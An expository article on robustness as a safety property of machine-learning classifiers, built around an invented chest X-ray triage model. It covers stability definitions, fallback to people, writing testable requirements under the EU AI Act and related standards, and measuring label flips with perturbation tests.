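# Robustness as a Safety Property of Machine-Learning Systems: Consistent Responses, Hazard Detection and Fallback to People

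## What robustness means and why it includes a fallback

Robustness is a safety property of systems that contain a machine-learning model. A robust system gives similar responses to similar inputs. In situations where that stability can't be relied on, it fails safely by detecting the danger and then stopping, switching to a simpler method or calling a person. Many authors use "robustness" in a narrow sense, to mean only the stability. Computer scientists have given exact definitions of stability, which is a mathematical property of a function. Failing safely is an engineering practice much older than machine learning, used for example in the safety valves on boilers. A machine-learning system needs both because it learns its task from examples.

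### A model that sorts chest X-rays

In a made-up example, a hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine" so that its radiologists read the urgent ones first. The numbers in the example are also made up. Each image has a million pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model is a function that takes these million numbers and returns two scores, one for each label. The label with the higher score is the answer. The function computes the scores by multiplying and adding, using millions of adjustable constants called weights. To set the weights, the developers collect 50,000 X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the average error on those X-rays as small as it can.

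That procedure does not cover images outside the collection. In ordinary software, a programmer would have written a rule for them, good or bad. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry, count it among the main differences facing certifiers that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. Nobody can write the missing rule afterwards either, because there is no mathematical definition of an urgent X-ray. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes the same point about recognising a cat in a picture, and notes that people use learned models for such tasks precisely because they lack a definition.

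Between the training examples, a model's answers depend on its inductive bias, the tendency of a given kind of function to run one way rather than another through the same points. Most of these answers are right, or the model would be useless, but some can be wrong. Suppose that for one patient's image of 1,000,000 pixels, the "urgent" score exceeds the "routine" score by 0.8, and that near this image the model behaves like a weighted sum in which changing any single pixel from black to white shifts the gap between the scores by only 0.00025. If every pixel then changes by 0.004, about one step on a grey scale of 256 steps, in whichever direction counts against "urgent", the gap shifts by 1,000,000 × 0.00025 × 0.004 = 1.0. It falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the answer flips to "routine", although a radiologist would see no difference between the images. If the pixels instead take steps of the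 same size up or down at random, the effects nearly cancel and the gap moves by something like 0.001. The answer can therefore stay the same through a great many trials with random noise even though a very similar image would reverse it.

Albarghouthi cites a demonstration that light vandalism to a stop sign can make an autonomous vehicle miss it. Models can also fail without an attacker. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, warns that complex models may pick up quirks of the training data that improve accuracy on similar data but fail when the data shift. If most of the urgent X-rays in the training data came from one portable scanner in the emergency ward, the model may have learned to treat the look of that scanner's images as a sign of urgency. A new scanner could then change the model's answers even if the patients stayed the same.

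### Stability around one image, and stability everywhere

The usual definition of stability concerns one input at a time. Write x for an image, F(x) for the label that the model gives it, and ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between two images. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a model locally robust at x, for a chosen distance d, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ d.

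Whoever writes the requirement has to choose d and how to measure distance, which could be the largest change to any single pixel, the sum of all the changes, or something else. Under the first measure, the X-ray above passes at d = 0.003, where no allowed change can shift the gap by more than 0.75, and fails at d = 0.004. The definition is hard to check because it covers every image in the neighbourhood, and there are far more of them than anyone could try.

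Some models return a number rather than a label, such as a drug dose or the distance to the car in front. To demand exactly the same number for every nearby input would be too much, and the natural demand is that the output should not move much when the input moves a little. The Lipschitz condition, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, puts this as

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖,

where f(x) is the output and L is a fixed constant: the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, states the condition for the neighbourhood of a single input, next to a looser one that only requires the output to stay within some tolerance. A function that satisfies the inequality for every pair of inputs is Lipschitz continuous.

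Labels are not numbers, so the condition applies to the scores underneath them, as *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) notes. For the gap between the two X-ray scores, L is 1,000,000 × 0.00025 = 250. If the gap is 0.8, the label therefore stays the same under any input change smaller than 0.8 / 250 = 0.0032. Leino and colleagues use the same reasoning with many labels. If each score has its own bound K, the top-scoring label stays the same within a distance d as long as its score exceeds every other score by more than d times the sum of the two scores' bounds.

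Local robustness concerns one image and its surroundings, but a hospital also wants to know about next year's patients, whose images do not exist yet. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) gives this limitation as a reason to study global robustness, which covers all possible inputs. The simplest version would require local robustness at every input, but no useful classifier can meet that requirement. If an urgent X-ray gradually blends into a routine one, the label must switch at some point, and the images just before and after the switch can be arbitrarily similar but have different labels. Leino and colleagues remark that only an "entirely degenerate" model can meet the requirement.

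They avoid this problem by allowing a third response, "no answer". A model is globally robust in their sense if any two inputs within distance d of each other get the same label, or at least one of them gets no answer. The model therefore gives no answer inside a strip at least d wide along every border between labels. They point out that, in operation, this is the same as wrapping an ordinary model in a routine that lets a prediction through only with proof of local robustness at half that distance. The drawback is that some inputs go unanswered. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, their network was both correct and provably stable on 63 per cent of cases at a large radius, better than any earlier method. The other 37 per cent got a wrong answer or had no proof of stability.

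Definitions of robustness over all inputs include meaningless ones, and most possible million-pixel images look like static. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* acknowledges that its property covers such noise, though in theory the property can be restricted to meaningful inputs. A model may respond consistently to patient data even if it responds inconsistently to static. Most verification work still aims to prove local robustness, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

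### Why a stable model can still be dangerous

A single line of code that returns "routine" for every X-ray would satisfy every definition above. No change to an image alters its answer, its Lipschitz constant is zero, and it has no border that needs a strip. If 30 of 1,000 patients are urgent cases, it is right about the other 970 but misses all 30 that the hospital bought the model to find. Leino and colleagues concede that a model which never answers is also globally robust. Such a model would not label any urgent case "routine", but the radiologists would be back to reading all 1,000 images in the order they arrive.

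These examples are exaggerated, but an ordinary model can have the same fault on some of its inputs. Suppose a model scores an image of a patient's collapsed lung far higher for "routine" than for "urgent". The wide gap makes the answer very stable. A certificate, which is a proof that no change within the stated limit alters the answer, would be valid for this image even though the answer is wrong and the patient would have to wait.

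Wurm defines robustness in two ways. In the first, every input in the neighbourhood must get a label specified beforehand. In the second, any label will do as long as every input gets the same one. If the specified label is correct, the first version excludes cases where the model gives the same wrong label throughout. Radiologists can supply the correct label for test images they have read, but nobody yet knows it for a new patient's scan, so only the weaker second version can be checked during use. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately, which is why Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, list correctness and robustness as separate properties to test.

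Requiring stability over too large a distance d can also force a model to miss a disease. Suppose an urgent image and a routine one differ only by a faint line at the edge of the lung, and the distance between them is at most 2d. The image halfway between them is within d of both. If the model is locally robust at both, it must give the midpoint the same label as each, so the two images get the same label and one of them is wrong. Leino and colleagues prove in general that if a model is locally robust at two points and gives them different labels, the points are more than 2d apart.

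### Failing safely

Every useful model gives unstable answers to some inputs and stable but wrong answers to others. Better training makes both kinds of input rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so the system around the model must have a harmless fallback for when they occur.

Drawing on safety engineering, Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown for lack of knowledge that could in principle be obtained. Training reduces average error, so it addresses risk but does nothing about situations that the training data do not represent. He also argues that for a model that will see only a handful of patients, the worst error matters more than the average.

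Engineers in other fields have long planned for the unforeseen. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, credit Moeller and colleagues with sorting their methods into four categories. An airship without hydrogen is an inherently safe design, because the hazard is absent. A beam that can carry several times its expected load has a safety reserve. Audits, training and posted warnings are procedural safeguards. The fourth category is "safe fail", in which a system stays safe even when it fails in its intended operation. The standard examples are the electrical fuse, the safety valve on a boiler and the dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. When a short circuit occurs, a fuse cuts the power before a fire can start.

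For a classifier, Varshney names the reject option as the counterpart, in which the model returns no prediction and a human operator typically examines the case. The usual trigger is a narrow gap between the scores, which is also the idea behind the strip along the border. This trigger works where training examples are plentiful, because there a narrow gap reflects a real overlap between the classes. In regions with no examples, the border rests on inductive bias alone, and distance from it means very little. A model trained only on adults may give a small child's X-ray a wide gap and a perfectly stable label. Varshney advises always sending such rare inputs to a person, whatever the scores. The hospital then needs a separate component to recognise unfamiliar images, because the scores cannot identify them.

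Sending a case to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh restrict manual examination to applications with sufficiently long time scales; on the scale of milliseconds, only something like the dead man's switch works. The X-ray department has minutes or hours, so a person is a realistic fallback there. Whether the failure is safe still depends on where the software puts images it doesn't label. If they go into the "routine" pile because the software has no other place for them, the reject option causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

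The idea has since entered public policy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published a draft of its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are advice, not law. One of their seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety". In its summary of that requirement, the Commission calls for systems that are resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and safe, "ensuring a fall back plan in case something goes wrong". A hospital following the guidelines therefore could not meet the requirement with a proof of stability alone. In July 2020 the group published a checklist for developers to assess their own systems.

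### How wide the word should be

Many people who want a fallback would not call it robustness. Albarghouthi uses robustness to mean that small perturbations of the input do not change the output. Safety is a separate class of properties, each of which forbids some bad state that depends on the task. For example, a robot in a plant must keep below a speed limit, and a collision-avoidance network must turn the aircraft right when an intruder comes from the left. Delseny and colleagues treat robustness and resilience as different challenges and discuss system-level questions only under resilience. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) makes a similar distinction, using robustness for how likely a system is to fail and resiliency for whether it can fail safely. Even *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which builds on Varshney, places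 techniques for model robustness under safety margins and treats safe fail separately.

The narrow usage is more precise. "The label stays the same within distance d of this image" is either true or false, and is definite enough that Wurm could work out how hard the question is to answer. For networks built from straight-line pieces, with distance measured as the sum or the maximum of the changes to the input, every violation has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Fails safely" can't be analyzed this way until someone has said what the harm would be and who is on duty. The narrow usage also makes it harder for a supplier to take an erratic model, add a rule that refers many cases to people, and sell the combination as robust.

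A different objection is that safety belongs to the whole system and never to a model. Suppose two hospitals run the same X-ray model. In one, a radiologist reads every image by the evening and the model only sets the order. In the other, patients labelled "routine" go home and nobody looks at their images again. A seriously ill patient wrongly labelled "routine" waits a few more hours in the first hospital but may die in the second. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) also looks beyond the model, proposing research on rule-based safeguards around it and on redundant, diverse architectures that compensate for its low robustness. Zhang and colleagues add that errors can grow or fade as they pass between components, so testing one part may mislead. This view keeps attention on the harm and allows people to make a system safer without changing the model. Taken strictly,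 though, it prevents a supplier who sells one model to forty hospitals from making any safety claim about the product. Safeguards can also compensate for only some of a model's errors. If the model is so erratic that 900 of 1,000 images go to the radiologists, it saves them little work.

The wide usage, which the European guidelines come close to, is useful because nobody can meet the requirement without including a fallback. However, robustness is then no longer a single yes-or-no question. In practice, different people are also responsible for stability and for the fallback. The supplier of the X-ray model can establish its stability in a laboratory, image by image, before the sale, but only the hospital can make sure that a radiologist is free when the model returns no label.

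## Writing the requirement: which changes must not matter

"Similar inputs should get similar responses" is too vague to test. One engineer might test a model that reads X-rays by rotating the images two degrees and pass it, while another might rotate them twenty degrees and fail it, and neither would have made a mistake. Before testing, someone has to write down which input changes count as small, which output must stay stable, and how much it may change.

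### The four parts of a testable requirement

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand. It draws on the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between four elements: the target is what must stay stable, the modifier is what changes, the domain is the range over which it changes, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the model fails. A requirement that says only "robust to noise" gives the modifier but not the target, domain or tolerance.

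For the X-ray model, four requirements might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Modifier | Domain | Target | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 30 per cent below to 30 per cent above the normal setting | Label of each image | At most 1 label in 200 changes |
| Scanner make | The three makes in the hospital | Share of urgent cases that the model finds | At most 2 percentage points below the average on any make |
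| Rotation | Up to 5 degrees either way | Label of each image | At most 1 label in 200 changes |
| Added noise | Any change of at most 0.003 per pixel | Label of each image | No change, or the image goes to a radiologist |

The scanner row has a different target because no hospital will X-ray the same patient on three machines just for a test. The tester has to compare groups of patients, and group figures can hide changes in individual patients' answers. Suppose a model finds 27 of 30 urgent cases on clean images and 27 of 30 on noisy ones, but misses three different patients the second time. The share found is 90 per cent in both tests, although six patients got a different answer. Tamponi and colleagues define the target as performance, so this model would meet their version of the requirement. Where the tester can make pairs of images, as with rotation or noise, it is safer to count changed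 labels as well.

The requirement must also say which measure of performance it uses. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter for children's videos with a shoplifting detector. The filter should let through only harmless videos, even if it blocks some good ones (high precision). The shop may accept false alarms if the detector catches most thieves (high recall). A hospital that wants its urgent cases read first will usually care more about recall.

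If the output is a number, so is the tolerance. Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an insulin pump in its robustness guide for companies. The dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits despite any small changes in the inputs.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the relevant modifiers depend on the use case, the data and the model. They illustrate this with two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States as well. Both teams compared how well the scores separated sick from healthy before and after the change. The comparison is good evidence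 that developers test for different changes, but weaker evidence that they need to. The kidney team also trained on slides from one source, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested on slides from another, the University of Aachen, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too. Neither test covered rotation, so a hospital that relied on either one when buying a model would not know how the model handles rotated images.

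People choose the tolerance arbitrarily more often than any other part of the requirement. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that a tolerance of zero is neither necessary nor realistic, and that showing the probability of a violation stays below a required threshold is enough. In their method, engineers derive the threshold by listing what could go wrong in the whole system, tracing each accident to the component failures that could cause it, and setting the acceptable risk by comparison, for example with a human doing the same job.

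The invented hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 3 per cent, or 1,200, are urgent. If every image arrives slightly rotated and the changed labels are spread evenly across urgent and routine images, a tolerance of 1 in 200 allows six urgent cases a year to be mislabelled as routine. If the hospital will accept only one, the tolerance for urgent images has to be 1 in 1,200. This reasoning works for accidental changes, but a low average rate gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare image that fails.

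### Distances between pixel values

The noise row requires a measure of distance between images. Most research uses a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. For example, the four pixels of a small image might change by 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.

- The 0-norm counts the pixels that changed at all: 2. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.4.
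- The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

A 0-norm limit suits a few dead pixels or a small sticker, an infinity-norm limit suits rounding errors spread over the whole image, and a 2-norm limit caps the total change wherever it falls. None of these limits is related to what a radiologist looks for. Here are three changes to a million-pixel X-ray, again with invented numbers. In the second, a swallowed splinter of metal, 10 pixels by 10, is the only sign that the case is urgent.

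| Change | 0-norm | 2-norm | Infinity norm | Should the label stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.004 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.004 | Yes |
| The splinter disappears: 100 pixels darken by 0.4 | 100 | 4 | 0.4 | No |
| The picture shifts sideways: 20,000 pixels along the ribs change by 0.5 | 20,000 | 71 | 0.5 | Yes |

An invisible change and the loss of the splinter, the only important detail, are equally large by the 2-norm. The harmless shift is larger than that loss by all three measures, so any limit that allows the shift also allows the loss. Norms are therefore useful for very small changes but misleading for larger ones.

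In research, whoever sets up a benchmark usually chooses the norm and the limit, and later work copies the limit so that results stay comparable. Comparability with past research is a poor reason for a hospital to adopt it. A radiologist can't say whether 0.003 is the right limit, but she can look at a series of increasingly altered images and point to the one where she would no longer trust her own reading.

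### Realistic changes, meanings and people

Another way is to list changes that happen in practice and measure each in its own unit, such as degrees of rotation, percentage change in exposure or millimetres of shift. AESIA gives the example of a photograph of a car that must still be classified as a car when rotated by 5 degrees. People who know the equipment can set the range for each change. For X-rays, these are radiographers and service engineers, who know how crooked a patient can lie.

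The list covers only the changes somebody thought of. A model can pass separate tests for rotation and exposure but fail when both change together. A simulated change may also differ from the real one. For example, multiplying all pixel values by 0.7 does not exactly reproduce the effect of a weaker X-ray beam. Some changes also look harmless but aren't. Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which would be an abnormality in a real patient.

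Changes to an image can be measured by subtracting pixel values, but changes to text can't. Tamponi and colleagues note that testers can alter text at the level of characters, words or sentences, with typing errors, substitutions or changes of style. The number of alterations is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. "No collapse of the left lung" and "new collapse of the left lung" differ by one short word but have opposite meanings, while "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" share no words and mean nearly the same thing.

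This problem appears in one of the Spanish guide's worked examples, a system that flags false complaints. The tester takes equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false, replaces 5 per cent of the words at random from a broad Spanish vocabulary, and checks how much the output changes. A 200-word complaint would have ten words replaced. If one of them is "not", a date or the name of the accused, the new text describes different events. A model that gave every variant the same label would pass partly because it ignored words that matter. AESIA offers the example only as an illustration, and a sounder version would use paraphrases that a person has checked. Checking takes time, and people will disagree about some of the sentences.

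When the inputs are descriptions of people, similarity becomes a moral question. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that a fair system treats similar individuals similarly. They wrote the rule as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for x, D measures the difference between two such sets, and d is how different the two people are for the task. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 65 and 75 per cent. This rule, now called individual fairness, is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, so it is a robustness requirement with an unusual distance.

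How much the rule protects borrowers depends on d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to argument, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. If the bank alone chooses d and counts postcode as a relevant difference, two equally reliable borrowers from different districts are far apart under d, and the rule lets the bank treat them very differently. A bank that refuses everybody also satisfies the rule, whatever d is, just as the one-line X-ray program that always returns "routine" satisfied every definition of stability.

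### Models that ignore too much

A requirement that lists only harmless changes rewards a model for ignoring changes, including ones that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits until people read a different digit. They kept each alteration within the distance over which the developers of certain models had trained for stability or even proved it. The models still gave the original label, which was now wrong, and where stability had been proved, the proof guaranteed this error. They also found that defences against the usual kind of attack, which changes the model's answer but not the correct one, made models worse on this kind.

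In the hospital, a model that is provably stable to changes with an infinity norm of up to 0.4 and labels a clean image "routine" must give the same label when the splinter is there, if the splinter changes the image within that limit. The requirement should therefore include a second list, of changes that must alter the answer. A tester could take urgent images, have a radiologist approve copies with the finding painted out, and require the label to change for most pairs.

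In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues examined how large the distance can be before this trouble starts. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the closest pair of training images with different labels was about 0.21 apart in the infinity norm. Researchers typically test that dataset with changes of up to 0.031. The gaps in the other image collections they measured were also well above the usual test distance.

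Because examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, any point within r of one example is at least r from every example with another label. A rule that gives each point the label of its nearest example is therefore right on all the examples and stable around them. So accuracy and stability don't conflict in principle on these collections, and Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy in robust models on the training methods.

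This is less reassuring than it seems. The rule exists for images already collected, and nobody has shown that a network can learn one that works equally well on new images. More seriously, the gaps are between collected images, and the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues fall inside them. Two chest X-rays from different patients may lie far apart just because the patients have different ribs, so the distance between them does not show how small a splinter can be.

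Dong and colleagues use r-separation to limit the radius around an input within which they treat its label as correct for every other input. This is a sensible upper limit because a larger radius could take in an image known to have a different label. When the correct label depends on a tiny detail, the safe radius may be far smaller, and only someone who knows the task can find it.

### The operating domain

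Each range in the X-ray table holds only under certain conditions, which the requirement has to include. Together, these conditions form the operating domain, within which the system is meant to work. For the X-ray model, the domain might be adults standing upright, imaged on one of three makes of scanner, with exposure within 30 per cent of normal. The label has to stay stable only inside this domain. If an image is so dark that the lungs can't be seen, it should get no label, even if a good image of the same patient would get one, and somebody should take the picture again. AESIA accordingly wants a high-risk system to detect when it is operating outside the domain defined by its intended purpose.

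A narrow domain makes the stability requirement easier to pass. If the supplier excludes portable scanners, the model may look excellent, but a hospital that takes 15 per cent of its 40,000 images a year on portable scanners will have to leave those 6,000 to its radiologists. A buyer should compare the domain with what Dong and colleagues call the operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They include this profile in their reliability estimate because a weakness matters more if the inputs that expose it are common.

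### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as some used in healthcare, hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's online text of *Article 15* requires providers to design these systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and for consistent performance throughout their lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially where it interacts with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must keep biased outputs from feeding back into its later inputs. Adversarial inputs come under cybersecurity, so a complete requirement for the X-ray model must cover both robustness and cybersecurity.

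Article 15 mentions a fallback only as an option, saying that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives a more concrete example: a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it leaves "certain predetermined boundaries", that is, its operating domain. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty.

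Article 14, on human oversight, also requires providers to build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Stopping the X-ray model could mean sending all new images to the radiologists in order of arrival.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under existing EU product-safety law. The second group would normally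 include a diagnostic model sold as a medical device.

### Where the standards stand

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on the authorities to prove that the system breaks the law.

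No harmonised standard for robustness exists yet, and the draft is hard to find because its number has changed. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, still listed "Accuracy and robustness" as Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series, and the working group was about to send its text to the Commission. The committee has since split the series into more parts. Part 1 is now logging, Part 2 transparency, Part 3 human oversight and Part 4 accuracy, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

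Robustness is now Part 5. DIN, the German standards institute, began its project for this part on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page, and listed no draft in late August. Human oversight was further along, and DIN's draft of Part 3 (2026) was open for public comment until 7 October. Older documents use the old number for robustness. The Spanish guide, which AESIA last revised in December 2025, refers readers to "prEN 18229-2".

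The remaining steps can go quickly. According to ETUC, the draft of EN 18286, on quality management, failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It was still published by the end of July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also allows a standard to skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. A robustness standard before December 2027 is therefore possible, though a part with no public draft in August 2026 has little time left.

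GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from a European research project, identifies the first two parts of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks as directly applicable to safety-critical systems. Part 1, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in December 2023, gives an overview of statistical methods, formal methods (mathematical proofs) and empirical methods (experiment and expert judgement). Tamponi and colleagues report that Part 1 describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", a standard that no useful model could meet. Part 2 covers formal methods, and had not become a European standard when they wrote in 2025. Part 3, on statistical methods, was out for ballot until 27 April 2026. All three parts cover only neural networks, but Genorma's *ISO/IEC PWI 24029-5* page shows that ISO and IEC received a proposal in May 2024 for a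 further part on how far the methods apply to other algorithms.

For now, the Spanish guide is one of the more practical documents a company can read for free. It isn't binding, and AESIA describes it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards are available.

### Whether the law should set numbers

Tamponi and colleagues call the Act's robustness provisions vague because they set general aims without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. Article 15 tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and methods of measurement. The law doesn't specify whether 1 changed label in 200 is acceptable, so two providers of the same kind of product can choose very different limits and both call them appropriate.

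There are still good reasons to keep the numbers out of the Act. The Act covers both X-ray models and programs that sort job applications, and no single tolerance makes sense for both. Even for X-ray models, the right tolerance depends on whether a radiologist sees every image by the evening. Test methods also go out of date faster than laws, and a committee can revise a standard without amending the Act.

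This defence works only if the standards turn out more specific than the Act, which Tamponi and colleagues doubt. The Commission has formally requested verifiable specifications, or at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from. But in a report, the Commission's own research centre, the JRC, favours a small number of requirements that are prescriptive and clear yet apply across all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, separate standards for each field that list the changes likely to occur there, and a public collection of test methods that providers can add to.

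Separate standards would help most with modifiers and domains, because hospitals use the same kinds of scanners and position patients in the same ways. Tolerances are harder to standardize because they depend on what happens to a patient after a wrong label. Article 13 of the Act already obliges the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness against which it tested the system, so a hospital can compare that level with the number of missed patients it will accept.

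## Measuring consistency by testing altered inputs

The most direct way to check such a requirement is to alter the inputs in the listed ways and see whether the model's answers change. Most of these tests need only the answers, so a hospital can run them even if the supplier keeps the product's inner workings secret.

### From the requirement to a test run

The invented hospital allows at most 1 label in 200 to change when an image turns by up to 5 degrees. To test this, it randomly selects 1,000 of last year's scans, excluding any the supplier used for training. A program makes ten copies of each scan, rotated by different angles within the range. The model labels the originals and the copies, and the program counts the copies whose label differs from the original's. The report gives this count, the number of scans, the angles and how the hospital chose the scans. It also lists every scan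 whose label changed, so that the developers can reproduce the failures.

A radiologist should look at a few dozen of the altered copies before anyone relies on the count. If the rotation program cuts off the edge of a lung, the changed label may be correct, and the error is then in the test. Zhang and colleagues have the developers rerun the tests after a repair, because it can introduce new faults.

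A program can't make some changes to an input. ISO (2025), in its draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 on statistical methods, describes two alternatives. The tester can look for pairs of inputs that differ only in the property being tested, such as X-rays of one patient at two exposures, or compare two separate collections, as the hospital must do for its makes of scanner. ISO also requires testing each change alone, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. Someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful, because four kinds of change at five settings each produce 625 combinations.

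### Tests that need no correct label

To measure accuracy, a tester needs the correct label for every image, and for X-rays that means paying a radiologist to read them. Zhang and colleagues call the lack of known right answers the oracle problem, and consider it especially severe for learned models, which people often build to answer questions nobody has answered yet. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether two outputs of the same model relate as they should. The tester has to know what that relation is, but not whether either output is right.

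ISO gives examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. Randomly swapping neighbouring letters, to imitate typing errors, should not change the software's answer. If a program judges whether a text is positive or negative, adding a positive phrase to the end of the text should raise the program's confidence in "positive", or at least not lower it by more than a set amount. The X-ray model allows similar tests. Rotating a scan by 3 degrees should not change its label. Pasting a simulated metal splinter into a scan should raise the "urgent" score, whatever the scan showed before.

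The one-line program that calls every scan "routine" would pass the looser version of the added-phrase test, since a constant score never falls. Only a test that requires the score to rise would catch it. A score near its maximum has little room to rise, so the tester might require a rise only for scans that initially score below, say, 0.9.

These tests need some computing time but no labels, so the hospital can run them on all 40,000 scans from a year. But they can't find errors that the model makes consistently, so the hospital still needs a smaller set of scans that radiologists have read.

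### Counting changed answers

Suppose a test uses n inputs and k altered versions of each. There are three common measures:

- **Accuracy under perturbation** is the share of the n × k altered versions that get the correct label.
- The **flip rate** is the share of the n × k altered versions whose label differs from the original's.
- The **affected share** is the share of the n inputs with at least one flip.

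Accuracy can stay the same when label flips cancel out, as in the earlier example of a model that found 27 of 30 urgent cases both times but missed different patients. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the probability of a label flip as well as balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight however rare it is.

The flip rate does not show how flips are distributed across scans. Suppose 1,000 scans, each with ten altered versions, produce 300 flips, a flip rate of 3 per cent. If the flips all fall on 30 scans that flip in every version, 3 per cent of scans are affected. If instead each version has an independent 3 per cent chance of flipping, a scan has a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, chance of having no flips, so about 26 per cent of scans flip at least once.

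The two cases need different remedies. Thirty unstable scans probably have something in common, such as a faint finding or an unusual posture, and the hospital can send scans like them to a radiologist. If the flips are scattered over a quarter of all patients, the hospital has no such group to send, but the model could label several slightly altered copies of each scan and return the majority label. This would remove most of the independent flips.

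The affected share also depends on how many versions the tester makes. With twenty versions instead of ten, independent flips would affect about 46 per cent of the scans, while the concentrated flips would still affect 3 per cent. A supplier who quotes an affected share without stating k, the number of versions, has therefore given an incomplete result.

### Benchmarks of ordinary damage to images

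To compare models, researchers apply the same alterations to the same public images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 75 corruptions, such as noise, blur, weather effects and compression, to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Later benchmarks have kept its main measure, the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates over all severities and divides by the same sum for a reference model. If a model gets 10, 20 and 30 per cent of images wrong at three levels of blur and the reference gets 20, 40 and 60 per cent wrong, the corruption error for blur is 50 per cent. The model's score is the mean over all types, and lower is better.

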